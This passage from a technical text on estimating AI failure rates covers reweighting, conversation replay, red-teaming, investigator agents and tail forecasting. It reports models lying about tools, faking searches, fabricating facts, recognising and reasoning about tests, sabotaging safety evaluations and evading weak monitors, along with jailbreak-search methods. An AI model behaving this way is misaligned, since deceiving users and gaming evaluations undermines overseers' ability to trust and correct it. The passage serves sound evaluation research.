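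2. On the real data, with a slightly higher chance, such as 7%.
3. On the real and synthetic data together, at 5%.

GESPI declares a winner if the first test does, or if the second and third both do. Since the first two use only real data, and the second is the less strict of them, the chance of a false positive is at most 7%. If the synthetic data match the real data, that chance is close to 5%.

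The same rule limits how much synthetic tests can help. If an assistant passes 1,000 real tests without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.30% at 95% confidence and 0.27% at 93%. GESPI's bound always lies between these two values, so a million perfect synthetic tests could lower it only from 0.30% to 0.27%.

Bashari and colleagues compared versions of a reasoning model on 15 problems from AIME25, a mathematics competition. Their "synthetic" data were 100 problems from another collection of competition questions, so this did not test model-written inputs. The model answered each problem several times and took a majority vote. GESPI detected the advantage of 64 votes over one, four or eight more often than the strict test on real data did, but about as often as the 7% test on real data alone. The extra problems therefore mainly kept false positives closer to 5%.

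GESPI had no noticeable advantage over the strict test when there was enough real data or when the synthetic data supported the wrong conclusion. The quality of synthetic data can also be hard to judge by eye. In another experiment, generated photographs of Siberian huskies looked realistic, but prediction sets calibrated on them contained the correct label only about 60% of the time, instead of the intended 95%.

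Tan and Zrnic consider an evaluator who has no real data for the current task but has real and synthetic results for earlier ones. They measure the gap between the real and synthetic results in each earlier task and use the spread of these gaps to widen and shift the current synthetic estimate. This works if the tasks are *exchangeable*, meaning that the current task is no more likely than any earlier one to have an unusual gap.

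For example, suppose a developer has tested 39 earlier assistants on both generated and real requests, and their real failure rates were between 0.6 and 2 times their reweighted rates. If the new assistant is exchangeable with them, there is a 2 in 40 chance that its ratio of real to reweighted rate is the highest or lowest of the group. Its reweighted rate of 0.23% therefore gives a 95% interval from 0.14% to 0.46%, which includes the true rate. This interval is for the rate that a real test of similar size would measure, and an interval for the underlying rate would also need to account for sampling noise. Getting an interval this narrow from real requests alone would require testing the new assistant on about 5,700 of them.

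Besides the Pew surveys, Tan and Zrnic tested the method on 73 models from Arena, a website where people compare the responses of two models. An automatic rater predicted which response people would prefer, and Tan and Zrnic treated each model in turn as a new one. Intervals computed as if the predictions were human votes should have included a model's measured win rate 90% of the time, but did so for only 19% of models. The corrected intervals included it for 91.8% and were typically 3.2 percentage points wide. People and the automatic rater judged responses to the same prompts, so the method corrected errors in judging rather than in the choice of inputs.

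The correction can also make an estimate too imprecise to use. In the Pew surveys, the corrected intervals included the true values in all 48 cases, but for approval within the president's party they averaged 44 percentage points wide.

The guarantee holds on average across comparable tasks, not for each one. A developer can measure real failure rates only for assistants that people have used, and a new kind of product may attract different users or fail in new ways. Tan and Zrnic let evaluators give more weight to the most similar earlier tasks, but the guarantee weakens as the new task differs more from them. If a small real sample is available, they suggest calculating one interval from it and another from the earlier tasks, dividing the allowed error between the two, and keeping only their overlap. If the intervals don't overlap, the developer has good reason to doubt that the earlier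 assistants are a fair comparison.

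## Drawing test inputs from the target distribution

The corrections so far keep the generated test set and change how much each result counts. An evaluator can instead use *unbiased sampling*, which means choosing test cases that follow the target distribution P. Every case then counts equally, and the share of failures is right on average. Such a set also helps someone who reads through 1,000 cases looking for unexpected failures, because the cases resemble real use, whereas reweighting an unrealistic set wouldn't change the cases they read.

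Test cases can come from records of real use, or from a generator if the evaluator discards or repeats some of its outputs so that their proportions match the target distribution.

### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling uses the importance weights to decide which generated cases to keep. Let M be the largest weight that any case can have. The evaluator draws a case x from the generator and keeps it with probability w(x)/M. The chance of drawing x and then keeping it is

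Q(x) × w(x)/M = P(x)/M,

so the cases that remain follow P exactly. Adding this up over all x gives an acceptance rate of 1/M.

The largest weight in the example is 3, so the developer keeps about a third of the requests. From 1,000 generated requests, the expected numbers are:

| Type of request | Weight | Chance of keeping it | Number kept | Share of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 100% | 300 | 90% |
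| Ambiguous | 0.3 | 10% | 30 | 9% |
| Manipulative | 0.025 | 0.83% | 3.3 | 1% |

Running the assistant on the remaining 333 requests gives a standard error of 0.34 percentage points, about twice the 0.173 points from weighting all 1,000. Rejection looks better when requests are easy to generate but expensive to run or label. With 1,000 runs on accepted requests, the standard error is 0.195 points, the same as for real requests, regardless of the generator. Weighting 1,000 runs gives a slightly lower standard error than this with the original generator, but a much higher one (0.422 points) with the generator that writes 90% manipulative requests. However, M is 18 for that generator, so the developer has to generate 18,000 requests to keep 1,000.

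For long texts, M can be very large. If every token in a 200-token text can be up to 10% more likely under P than under Q, M is 1.1^200, and the evaluator keeps about one text in 190 million. With free-form text, the evaluator often doesn't know the largest weight, and setting M too low has the same effect as clipping the weights at M. With M = 1, the developer would keep every ordinary request, 30% of the ambiguous ones and 2.5% of the manipulative ones. The resulting set would have a failure rate of 0.80%, the same as the estimate from self-normalised weights capped at 1.

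### Resampling in proportion to the weights

Resampling doesn't require a largest weight. The evaluator generates n cases, calculates their weights, and draws a new set from them with replacement, picking case i each time with probability

w(x_i) / Σ w(x_j).

In a typical batch of 1,000 requests, the weights add up to 900 for ordinary requests, 90 for ambiguous ones and 10 for manipulative ones, so a new set of 1,000 drawn according to these weights has about the right mix. But the new set contains only about 373 different requests. Each ordinary request appears three times on average, and most of the manipulative ones don't appear at all.

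The copies add little error if the assistant fails at random. If the request alone determines whether the assistant fails, the standard error is about 0.26 points, but the usual formula gives 0.195 because it treats the 1,000 cases as independent. Drawing the 1,000 cases from a larger batch mostly solves this. With 20,000 generated requests, the set has few repeats and a standard error of about 0.20 points. The larger batch also reduces a small bias that resampling shares with the self-normalised estimator.

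Both procedures use the same weights as before, so wrong shares for the types, or generated requests that are too crude, bias the failure rate just as they do in a weighted test. If the generator never writes manipulative requests, discarding or copying requests cannot add them. These mistakes are harder to notice than in a weighted test because the finished set looks like an ordinary sample of real use and no longer contains weights to check.

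### Replaying real conversations

A company that keeps logs can avoid weights altogether by giving its new model the messages that users sent to the old one. Conversations complicate this, because a user's third message depends on the model's first two replies. OpenAI's method, Deployment Simulation, keeps the old model's replies and replaces only the next one. Williams and colleagues, who developed it, proceed as follows:

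1. Pick user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message, which is called the *prefix*, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has tracked before.
4. Fix the instructions for an automatic grader for each kind of misbehavior, and use the share of replies that it flags as the forecast.
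5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) applied this method to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models of the GPT-5 Thinking series, from August 2025 to March 2026. The 20 categories of misbehavior were 11 kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine kinds of misaligned behavior, such as inventing a tool's results. Errors were measured as ratios, so forecasts of 5 and 20 for a true rate of 10 are both wrong by a factor of two. The paper reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 over three releases.

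The correlation between forecasts and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. However, some kinds of misbehavior are always far more common than others, so a forecaster who repeated the previous model's rates would probably also get a high correlation.

### The registered forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues made that comparison for GPT-5.4. On 6 March 2026, before the model's release, they publicly registered their forecasts and three hypotheses. They predicted that the forecasts would be more accurate than the previous model's rates, that they would also be more accurate than estimates from "Challenging Prompts", and that no new kind of misaligned behavior would occur in about 0.003% or more of ChatGPT replies. Challenging Prompts are real prompts that OpenAI had selected because they led earlier models to misbehave. To estimate rates from results on these prompts, the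 team fitted a line for each category relating three earlier models' results to their rates in real use.

For the first two hypotheses, they scored a forecast q by

−[K log q + (N − K) log(1 − q)]/N,

where K is the number of flagged replies among N real ones. The score is lowest when q equals the observed rate. They averaged the difference in scores over the categories and calculated how often a result at least as favorable would arise if each difference were equally likely to have either sign.

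After GPT-5.4's release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts, still without having looked at the outcomes. Once they had seen the outcomes, they found and corrected two errors in the figures for the baselines. The p-values changed considerably along the way:

| Version of the analysis | Against the previous model's rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
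| Forecasts from before the release | p = 0.6425 | p = 0.1348 |
| Revised forecasts, outcomes still unseen | p = 0.1989 | p = 0.0059 |
| After correcting the baselines | p = 0.6567 | p = 0.0469 |

The final result against Challenging Prompts has a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the team doesn't consider it confirmatory because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes. The pre-release forecasts, the kind a developer would have when deciding whether to release a model, didn't clearly beat either baseline. The win over Challenging Prompts also came almost entirely from three of the nine categories where that baseline existed. In two of those three, GPT-5.4 had not failed on any challenging prompt, so the baseline had little basis for an estimate.

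Three categories also had most of the influence on the comparison with the previous model's rates. Per 100,000 replies, the figures were:

| Category | Previous model | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would become about three times as common. It also predicted large falls in the other two categories, but both rose. The forecast was 21 times too low for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

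The results look better for the categories that changed most. Over the three releases, the real rate of a category of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them (92%) and the Challenging Prompts baseline in seven (54%). Three of the baseline's six misses concern extremism, where no model failed on the challenging prompts, so the baseline predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the baseline in seven.

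For GPT-5.4, the simulation was also more accurate than the previous model's rates in eight of the 11 categories that changed by that much, but in only three of the nine that changed less. Using the previous model's rates means assuming no change, which is bound to do badly in categories selected because they changed, and a developer doesn't know before the release which categories those will be.

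The third hypothesis held, since the search of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misaligned behavior. The threshold of 0.003% comes from the size of the sample. Among 700,000 conversations, a behavior at that rate appears about 20 times on average and has only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The conclusion therefore depends on the automatic search never missing a behavior that appears ten times or more. The main evidence for this is calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1 and would have been found by the same kind of search in a simulation of that release. But calculator hacking was fairly common, so finding it isn't a hard test of the search.

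### Old prefixes and an unfaithful environment

A replay can go wrong because users have different conversations with the new model, or because the model behaves differently in the simulation than in the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these two errors by running GPT-5.4 a second time, on prefixes from its own real conversations. The forecast error then splits into two factors:

forecast/observed = (rate on old prefixes/rate on new prefixes) × (rate on new prefixes/observed).

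The first factor is the *prefix error*. Its numerator and denominator use the same model and simulation but different conversations. The second is the *environment error*. In both its numerator and denominator, GPT-5.4 responds to the same kind of conversation, but one uses the simulation and the other uses the product. The two factors can partly cancel.

For GPT-5.4, the prefix error never exceeded a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for at least a factor of eight in the forecast for calculator hacking. The team suspects the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the software that serves real users, which they have since fixed. Tools are a more lasting problem, because a web search or file read can return something different on the second attempt.

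As with generators, the prefix error comes from a difference between Q and P, so better weights could reduce it. The environment error changes f, the chance that the system fails on a given input. Weights can't correct that, even if the prefixes perfectly represent real use.

A developer can estimate the environment error before a release by simulating the current model on its own conversations, for which the real rates are already known. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 and found a median error of a factor of 1.2, much of which could be chance. It also compared the simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, with the simulation of GPT-5.5 rather than with GPT-5.5's real rates. This comparison predicted a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from about 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. The simulation's distortion cancels if it changes both models' rates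 by the same factor, but it won't cancel for a behavior that depends on how a new model uses a poorly simulated tool.

Agents that write code are the hardest case, because a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 simulate the tool results in about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. They gave the simulator the original tool results, a copy of the code from the time of the task, a database of other tool results and read-only access to network services. A second copy of GPT-5.4 then tried to tell the simulated continuation from the real one. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. Random guessing would give 50%.

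That result is limited to one judge, which might miss differences that the tested model detects. Comparing rates of misaligned behavior is a more direct check, and the rates in simulated GPT-5.4 tasks were similar to those in real ones. OpenAI has since used the method for a larger step between models. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol.

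### WildChat as a public substitute

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, but they can replay conversations from WildChat. People contributed these conversations in 2023 and 2024 in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the users and their requests may differ from today's. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent production data. They also used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, and were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

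Sheahan and Carroll ran a related analysis with two more models, o3 and GPT-5, and 19 categories, so their figures aren't comparable with those above. About 95% of their WildChat forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. That is precise enough to tell common failures from rare ones, since the rates spanned four orders of magnitude, but far too imprecise to judge whether a new model is slightly safer than the last. Ranking the models within each category by their WildChat rates reproduced their real order only moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.57. However, a separate overall ranking of models from several companies agreed closely with one from synthetic audits.

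The forecasts were much worse in six categories that Sheahan and Carroll connect with agents, such as lying about tools and claiming to work in the background. They report errors about 37 times larger there than in the other categories. But they also report an average error of a factor of 3.6 over all eight misalignment categories, including these six. The two figures can't be the same kind of average, so the 37 is better treated as a sign of a large difference than as a measurement of it.

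Poor results on agents are unsurprising given the data. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and few involved anything like a long task with tools. If a company published the share of each type of request in current use, an outside evaluator could reweight WildChat to match. That would correct an excess of greetings or short questions, but it couldn't supply long agentic tasks, just as reweighting can't add manipulative requests to a test that has none.

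Outsiders also can't see the model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to judge whether a model is being deceptive. In the first analysis, hiding it from the graders raised the average error in the misalignment categories from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. In the second, the average error rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The effect there was greatest for concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled. This makes sense, because a grader who sees only a confident answer can't tell whether the model had doubts.

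### When models recognise a test

Another advantage of replay over generated inputs is that it gives the new model fewer signs that it is in a test. Williams and colleagues collected transcripts of GPT-5.2 responding to replayed conversations, a range of traditional tests, and real users. They then showed each transcript to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether it came from real use or an evaluation.

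| Source | Classified as an evaluation |
|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% |
| Traditional tests | 98.9% to 100%, depending on the test |

The copy seemed to rely mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to write the solution to a file with a particular name. The real conversations it misclassified were mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

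A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while answering, so the team also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment. These appeared in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of replayed ones and 26.8% of the tests for scheming (covertly working against the developer's instructions). The last figure is an average over an arbitrary mixture of tests. More than half of the scheming cases came from one test, about sabotaging a safety evaluation, where the share was 43.7%. In 13 of the other 14 tests, it was 4% or less.

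OpenAI says in a post on situational awareness that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. This awareness can make a model behave better or worse. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about how someone would grade or monitor them respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one might expect. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the failure rate in a recognisable test is a lower bound on the failure rate in real use.

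Reweighting can't remove this effect if every generated input is recognisable. Let f_test(x) be the chance of failure when the model takes request x for a test. The evaluator only ever sees labels produced under that condition, so even perfect weights lead to

E_Q[w f_test] = E_P[f_test],

which is the rate at which the model would fail in real use if it took every real request for a test. Suppose the assistant in the example fails half as often on every type of request when it recognises a test. The weighted failure rate would be 0.19% instead of 0.38%, and more tests would only make the wrong figure more precise. If 1% of the generated inputs passed as real, the evaluator could put nearly all the weight on those, but 1,000 tests would then be worth only about ten.

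Replay isn't guaranteed to solve the problem. The close match in the table is for ChatGPT conversations. With agents, as OpenAI points out, an inconsistency in the simulated tool results can reveal to a model that it is being tested even though the task is real, and newer models are better at noticing such inconsistencies.

### Rare failures, new uses and private evidence

A replay finds only failures that occur on the sampled conversations. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure behaviors that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

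Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could deliberately sample more of the risky conversations and then correct for the oversampling. This correction is unusually easy with logs because the developer sets each logged conversation's probability of entering the test. The weight is proportional to one over that probability, so nobody has to know P(x). For example, a developer could sort real requests by type and draw them in the mix that gives the lowest variance, which would reduce the standard error with 1,000 runs from 0.195 to 0.132 points. Sorting mistakes would make the estimate less precise but wouldn't bias it, because the selection probabilities would still be correct.

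None of this helps if real use changes. If manipulative requests rose from 1% to 2% of all requests after the release, replacing ordinary ones, a perfect replay would forecast a failure rate of 0.38%, but the real rate would be 0.58%. OpenAI's data suggest that such changes are common. For the typical category, the rate of misbehavior varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although some of this variation came from changes OpenAI made to the model's instructions. Williams and colleagues conclude that using only the most recent conversations would probably have improved their forecasts.

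New abilities are harder to allow for than gradual change. If a new model can control a computer and the old one couldn't, the logs contain no requests that depend on that ability, so no sampling method can draw any from them. The small prefix errors for GPT-5.4 come from a series of similar models released a few months apart, and the team warns against treating them as evidence that the method would work after a sudden jump in what models can do.

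Privacy limits both the data and who can check the results. The ChatGPT sample excludes temporary chats and users who don't let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, which may well leave out the people with the most sensitive requests. Outsiders can read the registered forecasts, but the real rates come from OpenAI's analysis of conversations that nobody else can see. The forecasts and the real rates also come from the same automatic graders. If a grader misses half the fabricated facts both before and after the release, the forecast will look accurate even though both rates are half what they should be.

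OpenAI changed its simulation so much after GPT-5.5 that it couldn't fairly compare the forecasts in that model's system card with what happened. It says it will prioritize such comparisons in future. An outside group that replays WildChat can't tell how far off its forecasts are unless the company publishes the real rates.

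## What red-team results can say about deployment

Replaying real conversations misses failures that are too rare to appear in the sample and failures on requests that nobody has made yet. Developers look for these with a *red team*, a group of people or programs that tries to make the system fail. The share of its attempts that succeed is the *attack success rate*,

a = Σ Q(x) f(x),

where Q is the distribution of inputs that the red team tries. It is a failure rate under the attacker's distribution, and it can be far from the failure rate in real use.

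### Existence, attack success and deployment

Red-team results bear on three questions that are easy to confuse:

- Existence: is there any input on which the system fails?
- Attack success: how often does this red team succeed?
- Deployment: how often will the system fail in use?

One correctly judged successful attack proves that the system can fail, but no number of unsuccessful attacks proves that it never does. A success on input x shows only that the failure rate in deployment is at least P(x)f(x), where P(x) is the probability that a user request is x and f(x) is the probability that the system fails on it. If users send that exact message once in a billion requests and the attack works half the time, the failure rate is at least one in two billion, a bound too low to be useful.

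The attack success rate can be high even when the failure rate in deployment is low. A red team that sends only manipulative requests to the assistant in the example succeeds 20% of the time, about 53 times the failure rate in real use. Some evaluators also count goals instead of attempts, and they count a goal as reached if any attempt at it succeeds. If each attempt works 5% of the time, independently of the others, a red team with 100 attempts per goal reaches 99.4% of its goals.

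Automated audits produce rates of the same kind. Bloom, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, generates test scenarios for a chosen behavior, such as self-preservation. Its "elicitation rate" is the share of test conversations that score at least 7 out of 10 for the presence of the behavior, which is a failure rate under Bloom's distribution of scenarios. In another study, of AI agents with broad permissions, Anthropic calls the failures it provoked early warning signs rather than real-world incidents, which is a claim that such failures can occur.

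*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) searched for prompts that cause unexpected behavior in six open models and grouped the successful ones into more than 1,300 patterns. It then sampled many responses for each pattern to estimate how often the behavior occurs. These rates, which estimate f(x) for the prompts in a pattern, range from 1% to nearly 100%. A pattern with a rate of 1% causes more failures in deployment than one with a rate of 100% if users write its prompts more than 100 times as often.

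### Redwood's injury classifier

In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured one system's failures on ordinary prompts and under deliberate attack. A language model added one sentence to short stories, and a classifier was meant to block every continuation in which someone got hurt. About 2.5% of the continuations in the original data contained an injury. After Redwood set the classifier to reject more than half of all continuations, an estimated 0.003% of the output on ordinary prompts still contained an injury.

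At that rate, someone reading random output would need to read about 30,000 examples to find a failure, which would cost around $10,000. Contractors who wrote their own examples, using software that helped them find effective wording changes, found a failure every 13 minutes, for about $8 each. In a later comparison, the software only doubled the contractors' speed, so most of the saving came from having people look for failures on purpose.

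Redwood then trained the classifier on several thousand of these examples. The contractors now needed 26 minutes per failure, and the estimated failure rate on ordinary prompts fell from 0.003% to 0.002%. In a test set of 100,000 examples, those rates amount to about three failures and two, a difference that could easily be chance. The classifier became harder to attack, but the data don't show whether it was also safer in ordinary use.

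Nobody can convert 13 minutes into 0.003%, or the reverse, because that would require the unknown probability that a contractor writes a particular text. The contractors could also write the continuation themselves, including sentences that the language model would almost never produce. Failures on such sentences are useful for training the classifier, but their importance weights are close to zero, so they contribute almost nothing to the failure rate in ordinary use.

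### The case for reweighting red-team results

In principle, importance weights could turn any red team into a proposal. A skilled attacker would simply be an efficient way of finding the failures to be weighted. This argument has four premises:

1. Real use has a stable distribution P.
2. The evaluator can compute the weights.
3. The attacks cover the failures that matter.
4. The judge is right about the unusual inputs that attackers produce.

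Malicious users are the main threat to the stability of the deployment distribution P. Those who find a request that works will repeat it and may share it, so P depends on the system's weaknesses and changes after release. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* adds that users may put more resources into an attack than the red team did.

The best reply is to separate ordinary users from attackers. If a share s of requests comes from attackers who succeed at rate a, the failure rate of the assistant is

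(1 − s) × 0.18% + s × a,

since ordinary and ambiguous requests together fail 0.18% of the time. With s = 1% and a = 20% this gives the familiar 0.38%, and if both figures double it gives 0.98%. The developer can publish such a range without claiming to know how attackers will behave. For someone determined to obtain one harmful answer, an average over requests is the wrong measure anyway. What matters is the effort needed for a first success, and a red team can measure that directly, as Redwood did.

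The weights often can't be computed because the search has no known Q(x). Nobody can write down the distribution of prompts produced by a person who rewrites a prompt until it works, or by a program that keeps the most promising of many variants. The stopping rule can also bias the reported rate. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, and the red team stops at its first success and reports one divided by the number of attempts, the reported rate will average 4.7%.

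An evaluator can avoid this problem by using the search only to design a proposal distribution, as Wu and Hilton did when they turned a jailbreak search into an importance sampler. More generally, the evaluator could train a language model on the successful prompts and draw new ones from it, which gives a computable Q(x). P(x) is still unknown for real users, but a developer with logs can oversample real requests that resemble the successful attacks and correct for the known selection probabilities. This approach is sound, but it gives up part of the original claim because the red team's own successes are no longer counted in the estimate.

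Red-teaming's coverage of possible failures is doubtful because searches concentrate on whatever works first. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that optimisation can miss failures by searching the wrong kind of input or by getting stuck. It can also find failures too rare to come up in practice. Reweighting would correct for the overrepresentation of these rare failures, but it can't add failures that the search missed.

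A defensive mixture formally restores coverage, but it finds a neglected failure only about as often as plain sampling would. Comparing the findings of several independent red teams can indicate how much is missing. Suppose one team finds 40 kinds of failure and another finds 50, with 20 in common. If all kinds were equally easy to find, there would be about 40 × 50/20 = 100, of which the teams found 70. Some kinds are usually hard for both teams to find, so the true number is probably higher. The calculation also doesn't estimate how often users will encounter these failures.

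Judges are least reliable where red teams search hardest. False alarms can easily outnumber rare failures, and a search guided by the judge's scores will move towards prompts whose responses the judge scores wrongly. Chowdhury and colleagues ran into this problem when their first judge for encouragement of self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as encouragement.

False alarms are fairly easy to fix, because people can check the few responses that a search returns. Chowdhury and colleagues had people label these responses, revised the judge's instructions wherever its verdicts differed from the labels, and repeated this until the two consistently matched. Missed failures are harder to fix, since nobody looks at responses that the judge passes. The Alignment Research Center considers a judge that is weaker than the system it monitors. If the judge detects a catastrophic action only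 occasionally, the estimated rate of such actions is too low but can still distinguish a dangerous system from a safe one. If the judge can never detect certain actions, and the system can identify which ones, a dangerous system can look safe.

### Trained investigators

Red-teaming increasingly uses models trained to write the prompts. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) train an *investigator*, a language model that writes prompts to elicit a described behavior. They first fit a model to generate prompts from the behaviors they produced. They then use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to make the investigator's prompts more likely to produce the target behavior. Further rounds encourage it to find prompts that earlier rounds missed.

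The investigator is meant to imitate the posterior distribution, which is the distribution of prompts given that the behavior occurred. By Bayes' rule, this is

P_0(x) f(x) / Σ P_0(x′) f(x′), summed over all prompts x′,

where P_0 is the distribution of prompts assumed at the start. If P_0 were real use, this would be P(x)f(x)/p, the ideal proposal for failures that depend only on the input. A perfect investigator would then also be a perfect importance sampler, at least for such failures.

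Reweighting red-team results to match deployment is difficult in practice because nobody can write down the distribution of real prompts, and because reinforcement learning favors prompts that elicit the target behavior over prompts that people are likely to send. Li and colleagues report a success rate of 100% on AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests, and a hallucination rate of 85%. These rates depend on the investigator that generates the prompts as well as on the tested model, so a weaker investigator would get lower rates from the same model.

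### The propensity bound

Reinforcement learning works poorly when the behavior is very rare, because almost every attempt earns no reward. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, addressed this in 2025 with the *propensity bound*. For each prompt x from the investigator, a separate proposal model writes the response y. It shows the behavior more readily than the tested model does. As *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) explains, the reward combines a score for the behavior with a correction for how likely the response is under the tested model:

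reward = λ S(x, y) + log M(y | x) − log R(y | x).

Here S is the score, λ sets its importance, M is the tested model and R is the proposal. The investigator's reward therefore rises as its prompts make the proposal's bad responses more plausible for the tested model, even if the tested model hasn't yet produced one.

A simple case shows what the reward bounds. Suppose the judge gives only yes-or-no labels and every response from R is a failure, so the score can be left out. The chance f(x) that the tested model fails is the sum of M(y | x) over all failing responses, and therefore

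log f(x) ≥ log E_R[M(y | x)/R(y | x)] ≥ E_R[log M(y | x) − log R(y | x)].

The left inequality holds because R may never generate some of the failures. The right inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. So the average reward can't exceed log f(x).

The bound is exact if R generates failures in the same proportions as the tested model. Otherwise, the bound's natural logarithm is too low by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of R's distribution from the model's distribution of failures. Suppose the model fails once in 10,000 responses and the divergence is 0.02 nats per token over 200 tokens, or 4 nats in total. The bound is then 1.8 in a million, about 55 times too low.

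Ordinary reweighting of the same responses would average M/R instead of its logarithm. The logarithms vary much less than the weights, so the bound gives a steadier signal for training, but it is always too low on average. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* points out that responses from the tested model itself become useful once an investigator's prompts begin to work. For those responses, the correction is zero and only the score remains.

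With a graded score, the bound reflects both how often and how strongly the model shows the behavior, according to *3b1b Talent*, a page about the partner organisations of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown. A single value therefore can't distinguish frequent mild cases from rarer severe ones.

Even a tight bound applies only to f(x) on prompts that the investigator wrote, while the failure rate in deployment also depends on P(x). Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk on Transluce's work, says these methods find situations that might elicit a behavior but don't establish how likely those situations are in the real world. She suggests measuring the behavior on real user data where it is available, or building realistic simulated users. The simulated users would again be a surrogate generator that differs from real use by an unknown amount.

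Because this is only a lower bound, a low value doesn't show that the model rarely fails. The value may also be low because the investigator writes poor prompts or because the proposal's failures don't resemble the model's own.

### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

Jones and colleagues start from a sample of queries instead of a search, and forecast what will happen when the number of queries is much larger. Their "elicitation probability" of a query is f(x), the chance that a response shows the behavior. Angell and colleagues predicted the worst case among new prompts from the shares they had observed, which can't yield a rate higher than any in the sample. The method of Jones and colleagues can, because it extends the tail of the distribution:

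1. Estimate f(x) for each query in the sample.
2. Convert each value to a score, ψ = −log(−log f(x)).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least ψ.
4. Extend the line until the share is 1/n. The score at that point gives the forecast for the highest elicitation probability among n queries.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, which predicts this shape for the tails of many distributions. The line also gives the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once. With enough queries, that chance can be high even if each one is unlikely to cause a failure.

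For the main test, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which can be done in a single run of the model. They made forecasts from small subsets of the queries and checked them on larger ones. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

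Across all sample sizes, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind, so it is reassuring that these were too low only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

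In these tests, one generator wrote both the small and the large samples, so the tests cover a change in the number of queries but not in their source. Jones and colleagues state that they assume evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They hope that past queries will often represent future ones, but warn that attackers adapt.

Suppose instead that the developer samples queries from a biased generator. The worst of 1,000 generated queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and along the line, −log f for the worst query shrinks in proportion to n^−0.2. Extending the line to 100,000 generated queries gives a forecast of about 0.4%. But if the generator writes manipulative requests 40 times as often as users do, and all the most dangerous queries are manipulative, 1,000 generated queries contain as many of them as 40,000 real ones. To forecast for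 100,000 real requests, the developer should therefore extend the line only to 2,500 generated queries, which gives about one in 100,000, about 400 times lower.

The correction is simple here because one factor applies to the whole tail. If the weights differ between queries, the evaluator can use weighted shares in step 3. A lack of variety is harder to correct because it can change the slope. If the same generator kept producing typical ideas and the exponent was −0.1 instead of −0.2, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 0.4% to 0.016%. The ten points might still lie close to a straight line, so the fit wouldn't reveal the error. And if the generator never writes the most dangerous kind of query, the line describes the tail of a different distribution.

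The method can also predict how a red team will perform, and the attacker's distribution is the right one for that purpose. Jones and colleagues used it to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many queries from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. The forecast was right in 63% of cases, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was more often better. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time. They also suggest updating the forecast during deployment, when the queries come from real users and a change in distribution does less damage.

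### A synthetic audit and real conversations

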